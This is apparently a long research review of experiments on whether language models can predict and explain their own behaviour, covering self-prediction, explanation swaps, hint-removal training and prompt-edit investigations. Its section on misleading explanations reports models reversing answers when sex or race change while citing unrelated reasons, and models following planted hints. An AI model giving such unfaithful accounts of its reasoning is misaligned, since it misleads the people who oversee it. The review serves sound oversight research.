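Binder and colleagues accepted much of this, agreeing that the words "if you were asked" make little difference and that multi-step reasoning is the likely mechanism. But they argued that two capable models can both work out who Bill Clinton's mother was because the facts are in their training data. GPT-4o's training data does not include what Llama would say after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and GPT-4o could not learn to predict this well from thousands of examples. They also argued that people learn about themselves in a similar way. Somebody who imagines standing at the lever in a trolley problem and notices what they would do may learn something about their values.

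The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the models' behavior than about the behavior itself. The chart of matches supports the commenter's description, since the cross-trained models also seem to have answered the rephrased question for themselves. But it doesn't undermine the finding that a model has difficulty predicting the target's answers when it can't compute them.

One commenter argued that a model with real access to its own answers should find this task almost trivial, yet the best models were right only about half the time. Binder and colleagues replied that the models had to work out their answer and extract a property of it in a single forward pass. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well when asked for them directly, but struggled to extract a property. OpenAI's models also vary their answers slightly even at temperature 0, which limits how accurate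 any predictor can be.

### "Are you sure?"

The experiment closest to predicting counterfactual answers had a different outcome. After a model answers a multiple-choice question, the experimenter asks whether it would change its answer if the user objected with "Are you sure?" This fits the left-hand column of the table in the first section better than the main test does, because the reader sees the original question, the target's answer and a proposed change. The prediction is a yes or no about a short answer, so the length of the response is not an obstacle.

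Binder and colleagues trained both Llama and GPT-4o on records of Llama's reactions to the challenge. On new datasets, Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Always guessing the most common reaction would have scored 50 per cent. They also found no advantage for self-prediction when the prompt contained somebody's opinion, for example that a Stanford professor favours option B, and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. These comparisons appear only in the 2024 preprint.

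GPT-4o trained on the main task, predicting second characters and first words, scored within five points of 50 per cent on both the challenge and a similar test with opinions, about the same as GPT-4o without that training. On a broader set of questions about a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, the trained model improved clearly on only one task, predicting its own tokens.

Llama's record contained a good deal of information about when Llama backs down, and GPT-4o could use it at least as well as Llama could. Perhaps both learned which questions tend to make a model back down, which an outsider could learn as well as the target. To simulate itself internally, Llama would have had to compute its reply to a message it had not yet received and compare that reply with its first answer. The scores show no sign that it gained an advantage this way, although it still had 25 points to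 gain. The two-point difference, in one pair of models, is too small to show that the outsider predicts better.

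## Swapping a model's explanation for another model's

Whereas Binder and colleagues varied who made the prediction, Mayne and colleagues varied who wrote the explanation. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared the target's own explanation with a cross-explanation, written by a different model that gave the same answer. If the self-explanation helps an outsider predict the target's answers more than an equally well-written substitute does, it must contain information specific to the target. This tests how well a model explains itself, not how well it predicts itself, because an outsider makes the prediction in both cases.

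### Questions drawn from existing records

The 18 targets came from five model families: six Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, four Gemma 3 and two Gemini 3 models from Google, three GPT-5 series models from OpenAI, and three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic. Each model answered two-choice questions from seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Three others are about whether an employee will leave, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and whether a bank customer took up a savings product. The seventh, Moral Machines, is about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

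For the first six datasets, Mayne and colleagues looked for counterfactual inputs among the records themselves.

1. They sorted numerical features into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, and removed duplicate records.
2. For each record, they found all the others that differed from it in one or two features, and skipped the record if there were fewer than ten.
3. They picked a subset of these neighbours with a mix of real outcomes, so that some of the patients had heart disease and others did not.
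4. They turned each record into a short description with a fixed template.

They then sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset. They used existing records to avoid impossible cases. When they tried an earlier method, in which a model edits one concept at a time, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. However, two datasets are less natural than the rest. The employee records are synthetic, and a program generated the car dilemmas. The researchers paired dilemmas that involved the same kinds of people in different numbers.

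The targets were poor at some of these tasks. On heart disease, none was right more than 61 per cent of the time, so a reader who always predicted the patient's real condition would have mispredicted the target in about four cases out of ten.

### What the explanations added

Every target's explanations helped the five readers on average. The gain ranged from 3.8 percentage points for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, to 10.8 for Gemma 3 4B. The NSG (the share of readers' errors that the explanations removed) ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

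The NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 43 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on Moral Machines. On Moral Machines, explanations by all four Gemma models made the readers less accurate, and the NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues also tested two targets on written questions about social stereotypes, with counterfactual inputs that a model had edited. The NSG was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Karvonen and colleagues found that the targets' original explanations of open-ended conversations did not help readers, and suggest that their result may be less favourable because the tasks were different.

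A good part of the gain seems to come from correcting the readers' tendency to expect a changed answer too often. When the target kept its original answer, readers without the explanation wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the reader. With the explanation, they did so in 12 to 20 per cent. Readers who see an altered record may well assume that the alteration matters, and reasons for the first answer would counteract that assumption, whoever wrote them.

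Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 12.9 per cent for the smallest Gemma, and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent for the other eight models they list. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car drove on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that the car should not take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, and its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive, without mentioning race or marital status. The model reversed its prediction when the woman was Black and divorced.

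In the income data as a whole, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. So although cases like these look like concealed bias, Mayne and colleagues suspect that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

The label "highly misleading" is also slightly unfair, because it covers cases that the readers would have got wrong without the explanation and cases in which the target happened to give an answer it rarely gives. To estimate the effect of this randomness, Mayne and colleagues put the same questions to two targets many times and calculated the score of a hypothetical reader who always predicts the target's most frequent answer. This gave an NSG ceiling of about 78 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The real readers reached 35 per cent for Gemma.

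Converted to accuracy, the ceilings are about 94 per cent for Qwen and 97 per cent for Gemma. Qwen thus departed from its usual answer on roughly 6 per cent of the questions, and no reader could have predicted those departures. Chance could account for much of Qwen's 7.4 per cent rate of highly misleading explanations, but for less than half of Gemma's 6.2 per cent.

### The swap

For the swap, Mayne and colleagues used the top three models from each family, except for Gemini, where they used both models. On each question, they replaced the target's explanation with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer as the target, and averaged the results over all the substitutes. According to the paper's main text, the readers came from neither the target's family nor the writer's.

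| Target family | NSG with self-explanations (%) | NSG with cross-explanations (%) | Uplift in NSG (points, 95% interval) | Share of the benefit that cross-explanations give (%) | Uplift in accuracy (points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88 | 1.2 |
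| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92 | 0.7 |

We calculated the last two columns from the published figures. The share is the NSG with cross-explanations divided by the NSG with self-explanations. To convert the uplift to accuracy, we multiplied it by the room for improvement, which was 27 to 29 points for these targets. The conversion is approximate because the published accuracies average over all five readers, including those the swap left out.

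An explanation from an unrelated model gives readers about nine tenths of the benefit of the target's own explanation. The target's own explanation adds another 5 to 12 correct predictions per thousand. The intervals exclude zero in every family, so this difference is probably real on these datasets, but most of what readers gain from explanations isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

Better writing doesn't account for the uplift, because all five model families show one. If GPT-5 models just wrote clearer explanations than other models, their explanations would also help readers predict Claude and Gemini, and those families would show a deficit.

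The paper's appendix repeats the test with all 18 models. The uplift rises to 4.0 points of NSG for Qwen (3.4 to 4.6) and falls to 0.8 for Gemma (0.1 to 1.4), while it hardly changes for the other three. Among the datasets, the uplift is largest on breast cancer (4.6 points) and smallest on Moral Machines (0.9). It also tends to be larger for targets whose explanations help readers more in general.

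The effect is small enough that the choice of readers matters, and the paper describes that choice inconsistently. The main text excludes readers from both the target's and the writer's families, but the appendix's formula excludes only those from the writer's. If the researchers followed the formula, Qwen 3 32B, the weakest of the five readers, read the substitute explanations for Qwen targets but not the targets' own. Judging by the readers' average accuracies, this would favour Qwen's self-explanations by perhaps half a point to a point, about the size of the Qwen uplift. It would make almost no difference for GPT-5 or Claude, and it would count against Gemini, whose family includes the strongest reader. The discrepancy therefore can't explain the overall pattern, but it makes the Qwen result less certain.

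### Where the uplift could come from

Mayne and colleagues take the uplift as evidence of privileged access, but they also consider one rival account. Most of the targets are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. A target can draw on this hidden text when it explains its answer, while a substitute writer can't. The uplift could therefore come from access to the text, and any writer with the same access could do equally well.

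They reply that the Gemma 3 models are not reasoning models and still show an uplift. This is fairly weak evidence, since Gemma's uplift is the smallest of the five and is barely above zero when all the Gemma models are included. Another test in the appendix gives stronger evidence. It swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at different settings of reasoning effort. With reasoning off, the uplift was 3.4 points of NSG for Sonnet (1.7 to 4.9) and 8.9 for GPT-5.2 (4.5 to 13.2). With reasoning on, it was between 4.9 and 6.5 for Sonnet and between 4.7 and 6.6 for GPT-5.2. The uplift evidently doesn't depend on a hidden reasoning trace. These uplifts are equivalent to 1 to 2.5 points of accuracy. They are larger than in the main test, perhaps because these two models differ more from each other than the average pair does.

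A model without a hidden trace may still reason in its visible output. The experimenters randomly asked for the explanation before or after the answer. A target that explains first can base its answer on the reasons it has just written, much as a reasoning model does. The published uplift combines results from both orders.

Another difficulty with substituting explanations is that two models can make the same prediction about an employee while following different rules. The paper gives an example in support of privileged access. Sonnet and GPT-5.2 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her tenure of less than three years, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior position, given her age and degree. In the counterfactual input, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 then predicted that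 she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five readers were right when they used the target's own explanation and wrong when they used the other model's.

Each explanation in this example is a good guide to the model that wrote it, but GPT-5.2's explanation fails as a guide to Sonnet because it describes GPT-5.2. The substitute models explained their own answers and had no information about the target. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the target's inputs and outputs, but to support this they would need a comparison with a better-informed model. An outside model could study the target's answers to a few hundred other records and then explain the target's answer to this one. If readers predicted the target as well with that explanation, the uplift would reflect familiarity with the target's habits, which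 an outsider can acquire. The cross-trained model plays a similar role in the experiments by Binder and colleagues. A simpler check would use only substitute explanations from models that agree with the target on most of the neighbouring records.

Such a record could be very informative. In a side experiment with the Qwen models, readers started from the changed question alone. Seeing the target's original answer and explanation then helped them most with Qwen 3 0.6B, although its explanations were the least useful by the standard measure. This model almost always chose the same option regardless of the details in the question, so a reader who had seen fifty of its answers would hardly need an explanation.

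Even if the uplift survived a better-informed rival, the target might not have observed anything about its own workings. A model that has learned to treat short tenure as the main reason people leave will probably give that reason when asked, and will also answer accordingly when the tenure changes. The explanation and the later answer match because both come from the same opinion about employees. Similarly, a doctor who thinks age is decisive will say so and diagnose accordingly, without needing to observe her own brain. If so, self-explanations contain information about the target that is useful to anyone overseeing it, but "privileged access" would mean little more than holding one's own opinions.

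Mayne, Kang and colleagues are more cautious in a forum post about the study than in the paper. They say in a footnote that models might introspect on their reasoning, or might just have learned facts about themselves in training, for example because long tasks reward a model for planning around its own abilities. The swap can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### When the target is also the reader

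The swap excludes the predictions that Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash made about themselves, and the paper's charts give no exact figures for those predictions. Sixteen numbers would be enough to check for a self-prediction advantage: each of the four models' accuracy at predicting each of the four, including itself, without explanations. If a model predicted itself better than the other three predicted it, after allowing for how well it predicts models in general, it would have an advantage that the swap can't show. The questions are public, so another team could also run the comparison from scratch.

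The ceilings calculated above suggest that projection alone could put the target far ahead of outside readers. Qwen 3 32B gives its usual answer about 94 per cent of the time. If it projected, its answer would match the one it gave as the target at least 88 per cent of the time. (Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the other, and 0.936² + 0.064² is about 0.88. Differences between questions can only raise this figure.) For Gemma 3 27B, the minimum is about 95 per cent. The five readers averaged only 81 per cent on each of these targets, even with explanations.

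Probably none of the four models did this. The prompt told them to simulate somebody else's reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues say the readers' results followed similar patterns across targets. But they checked for family preferences only in how much explanations helped, so they could have missed a model that was much better at predicting itself but gained no more from its own explanation.

A model may also be able to explain an answer without knowing when that answer would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, an earlier study by Mayne and other co-authors, models could not reliably produce a good example of an input that would have changed their decision. That task requires the target to predict its own answer to a new case, whereas in the swap it only has to give its reasons, and the reader works out what follows from them.

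## Predicting what removing a hint would change

The models that failed to find inputs that would flip their own decisions had not been trained for the task. Two studies with three authors in common provide that training by teaching a model to predict whether its answer would change without a particular part of the prompt, called the cue, and what the new answer would be. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a target model with a different model given the same training. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a target's predictions track changes in its own behaviour.

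Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that, after equal training, a model explains its own internal computations more accurately than another model explains them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses the same name for a stronger claim, that a model naturally stores information about its own computation, and treats that claim with caution because the evidence is mixed. It is stronger because the hypothesis Li and colleagues tested is only about scores, and one model could outscore another without storing such information.

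### The hint-removal task

The questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each.

1. The experimenters add a hint that names one of the four options at random, such as "Hint: The answer is B".
2. They record the target's most likely answer with the hint and without it.
3. They turn the two answers into a label. If the target answers A with the hint and B without it, the label is that the answer would change to B. If it answers B both times, the label is that the answer would remain B.
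4. They fine-tune a reader to produce this label from the question and the hint.

Both papers call the label an explanation because it indicates whether a part of the input mattered. In the earlier sections' terms, the label is a prediction, and a target that produces it is simulating itself. The reader doesn't see either of the target's answers.

The target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Li and colleagues trained one reader from Qwen3-8B itself and another from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each on 12,642 questions, and tested them on 1,395 others. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. It is the average of the scores for the "change" and "no change" cases, so a reader can't do well by always predicting the more common one.

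| Reader | Whole prediction correct (%) | Answer without the hint correct (%) | Whether the answer changes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained | 83.4 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cross-trained | 58.1 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 35.3 | 44.4 |

The self-prediction advantage is 25 points, larger than any that Binder and colleagues found. It comes entirely from training. Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer on about two-thirds of the questions.

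The first version of the paper, from November 2025, claimed privileged access on two of its three tasks, and the February 2026 revision claims it on all three.

The size of the advantage makes more sense given that a reader mainly needs to know what Qwen would answer without the hint. A random hint disagrees with that answer about 75 per cent of the time, and Qwen's answer changed on 67 per cent of the test questions, so Qwen followed roughly nine in ten of the hints that disagreed with it. A reader that knew Qwen's answer without the hint, and assumed that Qwen always follows the hint, would therefore get about 92 per cent of the predictions right. The self-trained Qwen can find this answer by projection, ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama has to guess what another model would answer.

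Knowing the correct answers would not be enough for Llama to match the self-trained Qwen. Guo and colleagues measured the original Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU at 73 per cent, so an outsider that knew every correct answer but nothing about Qwen's mistakes would name Qwen's answer about 73 per cent of the time, close to Llama's 71.6 per cent. By the same rough calculation, it would get about 67 per cent of the whole predictions right. The self-trained Qwen named its own answer 90.6 per cent of the time, so it must have predicted most of its own mistakes. A much stronger outsider might learn to predict some of those mistakes from 12,642 examples, but the comparison didn't include one.

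This may also be why the target had no advantage in the "Are you sure?" test, where the reader already had the target's answer and didn't have to work it out as it does here.

### Similar models do well too

Two other tasks in the study concern activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In one, the reader receives a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and describes what kind of text activates it, such as city names. In the other, the experimenters take the text "Paris is the capital of", overwrite some of Qwen's activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and ask the reader whether and how Qwen's next word would change. The self-trained Qwen got 64.0 per cent of these predictions right, the cross-trained Llama 54.1 per cent and the untrained Qwen 5.0 per cent.

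The description task included several outsiders that resembled the target to different degrees. The second column of the table shows how closely each reader's activations match the target's on the same text. The third gives a judging model's score for descriptions of held-out directions of the kind used in training. The fourth shows how well the descriptions predict activity for whole activations, which the readers had not trained on.

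| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity of activations (%) | Held-out directions (score out of 100) | Whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.5 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Similarity predicted success fairly well, especially on whole activations, and it mattered more than size. The 70B model's activations have a different format, so it needed an extra layer to translate the target's activations. The model scored 63.9 on held-out directions when this layer started from random values, and 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained the layer to line up the two models' activations.

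But Llama 3 8B described the activations of the target, Llama 3.1 8B, as well as the target did. When Google's Gemma 2 9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version did better than the target, with 57.1 per cent compared with 43.5. These results don't show privileged access if that means access no other model has. They fit the intermediate possibility from the first section, that models predict similar models well and each is most similar to itself.

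The hint task might turn out the same way. The only outside model in it came from another family, so a model from Qwen's own family with much the same exam answers could have closed part of the gap. But similar models have a special advantage in the description task, because the reader has to take in a piece of the target's activations directly, whereas the hint task uses only text.

### Learning from out-of-date labels

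Li and colleagues kept the target fixed, so their self-trained Qwen predicted what Qwen had done before the training, not what it would do afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a model trained this way may keep describing how it behaved before the training, and Guo and colleagues tested whether it does.

They started with Qwen3-8B, recorded its behaviour and fine-tuned it on labels derived from that record. They never updated the labels. The training minimized a loss with two parts:

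loss = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

In the first part, the explanation term, q is a question about removing the cue, e is the label, and p(e | q) is the probability that the model in training gives to that label. This term shrinks as the model learns the labels. The second part penalises behavioural drift. For an ordinary prompt x, it compares the original model's probabilities for each answer y with the current model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight of the penalty, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

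The penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it. On the hint task, the trained model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 80 per cent of held-out questions. Because the two models differed on the rest, the experimenters could score the same predictions against each model's behaviour. Suppose the original Qwen answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained Qwen answers B both times. A prediction that removing the hint would change the answer to B is then correct for the original model but wrong for the trained one, whose answer would remain B.

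They trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first was the MMLU hint task. The second used 24,966 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, and the model gives a verdict. The cue is a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that affects whether the model treats the story as the user's own. In the third, the model receives a harmless or harmful request, and another model judges whether the full reply is a refusal. The cue is a sentence about who is asking, such as a helper at an after-school homework programme.

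On all three tasks, the trained model predicted its current behaviour better than the original behaviour in its labels, a result Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. On the hint task, its predictions scored about 88 per cent against current behaviour and 78.5 per cent against original behaviour. When the two behaviours differed, its predictions matched current behaviour 79 per cent of the time on hints, 82 per cent on the Reddit verdicts and 63 per cent on refusals. The weaker result on refusals is unsurprising, since whether a reply is a refusal can depend on much more than its first word.

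Without the penalty, the model instead predicted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. During training on the hint task, agreement with the original model's answers fell to about 54 per cent without the penalty and 86 per cent with it. Most of that drift was in answers to questions with the hint. The worry about stale self-descriptions is therefore justified for this kind of training, though the penalty seems to remove the problem.

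### What this adds to a comparison between two models

Guo and colleagues score a single set of predictions against two answer keys, so any weakness in the reader affects both scores. This avoids the risk of comparing two readers when one is worse at the task. The training also pushes the model towards the original behaviour, so a model that had only memorized its labels would do better on the wrong key.

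Guo and colleagues found that the model's mix of behaviours stayed roughly the same, and that its predictions scored above 88 on F1 both for answers that changed and for answers that didn't. This is evidence against the objection that its behaviour had drifted towards something easier to predict. If it had come to ignore nearly every hint, for example, it could have scored well by always predicting no change.

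They also trained a second copy of the original Qwen to predict the drifted model's behaviour, using labels that described that behaviour correctly. This copy was 78.5 per cent accurate, the same as the drifted model had been at predicting the original, so the new behaviour was apparently no easier to learn than the old. But the drifted model predicted its own behaviour with about 88 per cent accuracy, even though its training labels described the original model.

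The second copy is also an unusually strong outside predictor, because it started with the same weights as the target and learned from accurate labels. It still scored nearly ten points lower. Its own behaviour had also drifted, and like Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models, it predicted itself better than it predicted the target.

Projection would produce all of these results, since it follows a model's present behaviour regardless of the labels. Guo and colleagues describe the result as possibly a stronger form of privileged access than an advantage over another model, but they do not claim that the models are aware of their own thinking or have full access to their internal computations.

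### Evidence from inside the model

Guo and colleagues suggest that training leads the model to report on its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces that behaviour. This is close to the internal simulation that Binder and colleagues inferred from behaviour alone. Guo and colleagues looked for this reuse directly with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

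They took pairs of questions with the same hint but different outcomes. Removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question and leave its answer to the other alone. They copied the activations at one layer and one word position from the first question's run into the second's, and measured how far this moved the model towards the first question's answer:

shift = (patched score − unpatched score) / (source score − unpatched score)

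The scores are the model's raw preferences for an answer. A shift of 0 means the copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the first question's result. The same copying was then repeated while the model was predicting whether its answer would change, and the shift in that prediction was measured. Each combination of layer and position gives two shifts, one for the behaviour and one for the prediction.

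In the model trained with the penalty, changes that moved the answer a long way also tended to move the prediction a long way in the same direction (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original Qwen.

Some correlation is expected because a model has to read the same question for both purposes. The original Qwen is a poor baseline for how much, since it scored only 14 to 18 per cent on the three tasks with a few examples in the prompt. The model trained without the penalty is a better baseline because it had learned to predict the original behaviour reasonably well. Its lower correlation suggests that the penalty led to more sharing between the two computations. The experiment shows that the same places in the network matter for both outputs, but it doesn't trace the steps from one to the other.

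A more serious gap is that the correlation of 0.89 concerns the model's answer with the hint present, whereas the model has to predict its answer without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the answer to the hint-free question, the largest shifts were about half as big. The correlation appeared only when they copied from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer wouldn't, and they can't explain why it disappeared in the opposite direction. This test is also noisier, because the words at the patched positions differ between the two prompts. So the evidence for shared computation is good for the model's actual answer but weak for the counterfactual answer it has to predict.

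### How accurate the labels have to be

The penalty acts on behaviour, so it isn't obvious why it should affect which behaviour the model predicts. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Consulting its own answer is a good way for the model to learn the labels if they mostly match what it would do now, but this method will often be wrong if they describe a model that behaves quite differently.

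When they varied the penalty weight λ, the coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, roughly where the drift also fell sharply. Because the labels described the original model, this result can't separate the effect of closeness to the labels from that of closeness to the original model. In a second experiment, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest gave a random wrong answer.

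When at least 70 per cent of the labels were correct, the model predicted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 per cent or less, its accuracy on both collapsed. Its agreement with the original model stayed at about 50 per cent throughout, so closeness to the original can't explain the difference between these results. The model's greater accuracy on its current behaviour is less surprising here than in the main experiment, because the correct labels described the current model. The model can also learn when nearly a third of the labels are wrong, which is the more useful finding.

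The labels can even come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour near its starting point. The two models' labels agreed on only 53 per cent of the questions. Even with Llama's labels alone, the trained Qwen predicted its own current behaviour better than it predicted Llama's behaviour or the original Qwen's. However, using Llama's labels lowered its accuracy on its own current behaviour from 88 to 69 per cent.

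An agreement rate of 53 per cent is well below the 70 per cent threshold, so the threshold doesn't hold in general. Different experimental settings may explain the conflict. In the relabelling experiment, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) five times their usual one, because at the usual rate even very inaccurate labels did little harm. The level of disagreement that harms a model probably depends on how strongly training pushes it towards the labels.

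Other results show that agreement isn't the whole explanation. At very high learning rates, the model drifted far from the original, which should have weakened the coupling, but the gap in favour of current behaviour grew. When the experimenters trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, the coupling appeared only with larger sets, even though the behaviour drifted in every case. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when coupling emerges is incomplete. The basic effect seems better supported than that account, since it also appeared on the hint task in four other open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

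### Answers that no outsider could work out

Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour and found that its self-predictions partly changed to match. Guo and colleagues ran a more demanding version with nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They taught Qwen fixed answers to a set of these questions while training it on predictions for ordinary MMLU questions, but never on predictions for nonsense questions.

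It nevertheless predicted with 90.5 per cent accuracy the effect of removing a hint from the nonsense questions it had been trained on. A Qwen model trained only on the hint task did no better than chance at predicting this model. The comparison was unfair because the Qwen model had not been trained on the answers to the nonsense questions. Another model trained on the same answers could presumably have made many of the same predictions.

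Qwen's result on new nonsense questions is harder for an outsider to match. These questions have no correct answers, and Qwen's choices were spread almost evenly over the four options, yet its predictions were right 79.8 per cent of the time. Qwen followed the hint when given one, so the difficult part was naming the option it would have picked without it. General knowledge doesn't help with that, and neither does knowing how AI models usually answer. Qwen could do it by making the arbitrary choice again, which would be projection with little help from any other knowledge.

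The coupling also survived more ordinary further training. Guo and colleagues mixed the prediction training with real user conversations, warmly worded replies that make models more likely to flatter, general web text, or blunt refusals of harmful requests. In each case, the model predicted its changed behaviour better than its original behaviour, and better than a model without the additional training predicted it. A developer might use such predictions to notice side effects of training without collecting new labels, but rare side effects would be easy to miss. In the refusal data, a stated role so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to predict that change.

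Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, and don't know whether the ability would carry over to other kinds. Karvonen and colleagues object that such tests have one known cue and one predefined behaviour. When they used more varied edits, they did not find the advantage that Li and colleagues reported. They also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

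## Predicting the effect of edits to real conversations

People who see a strange reply in a real conversation rarely know which part of the prompt caused it. To study such cases, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline released in August 2026. It looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. Each edit then becomes a question for a reader, who predicts whether it would have changed the model's behaviour.

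### From a coding mistake to a yes/no question

Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

1. The target answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single reply, and this question stays fixed from then on.
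3. An agent running on Opus 4.6 edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judging model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards the weaker cases.

In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57 per cent of replies, and replacing only one of the two original names removed most of the errors. The mistake didn't depend on the rest of the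 script, because Gemma still got the range wrong 93 per cent of the time when given the function alone.

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they leave out the rest. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. False claims are usually plausible, because the agent selected those edits as promising enough to test. A separate model describes each edit without being shown its result, so that the wording doesn't reveal whether the claim is true.

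The target receives the claim as a follow-up turn in the original conversation, which contains its own reply. The claim includes how often the behaviour occurs on the original prompt. The target answers yes or no. An outside reader gets the same transcript and claim.

Some of these questions would be hard for anyone to answer. In one run with written reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

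### Untrained models asked about themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to judge claims of this form about planted hints. In one set, a user retells a dispute from Reddit and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question includes a hint, such as a professor's view of the answer. The target's answer always agrees with the hint, and the reader judges whether the target would have given the same answer without it. In half the cases, it would have. The table shows how often each reader predicted that removing the hint would change the answer. The outside reader is Opus 4.8, a later version of the model that ran the investigations.

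| Target | Reader | Opinions: hint mattered (%) | Opinions: hint did not matter (%) | Exams: hint mattered (%) | Exams: hint did not matter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained on claims | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained on claims | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
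| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

Untrained Qwen3-8B said yes to almost everything, so it was right half the time, no better than chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B said no too often. Opus had no access to Qwen3-8B's weights, yet it was right in about 78 per cent of the opinion cases and 83 per cent of the exam-question cases.

Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself aren't consistently biased in one direction. In the hint-removal study by Li and colleagues, which used different wording, the same untrained model rarely predicted a change. Its answers seem to depend more on the question's wording than on anything it computes about its own behaviour.

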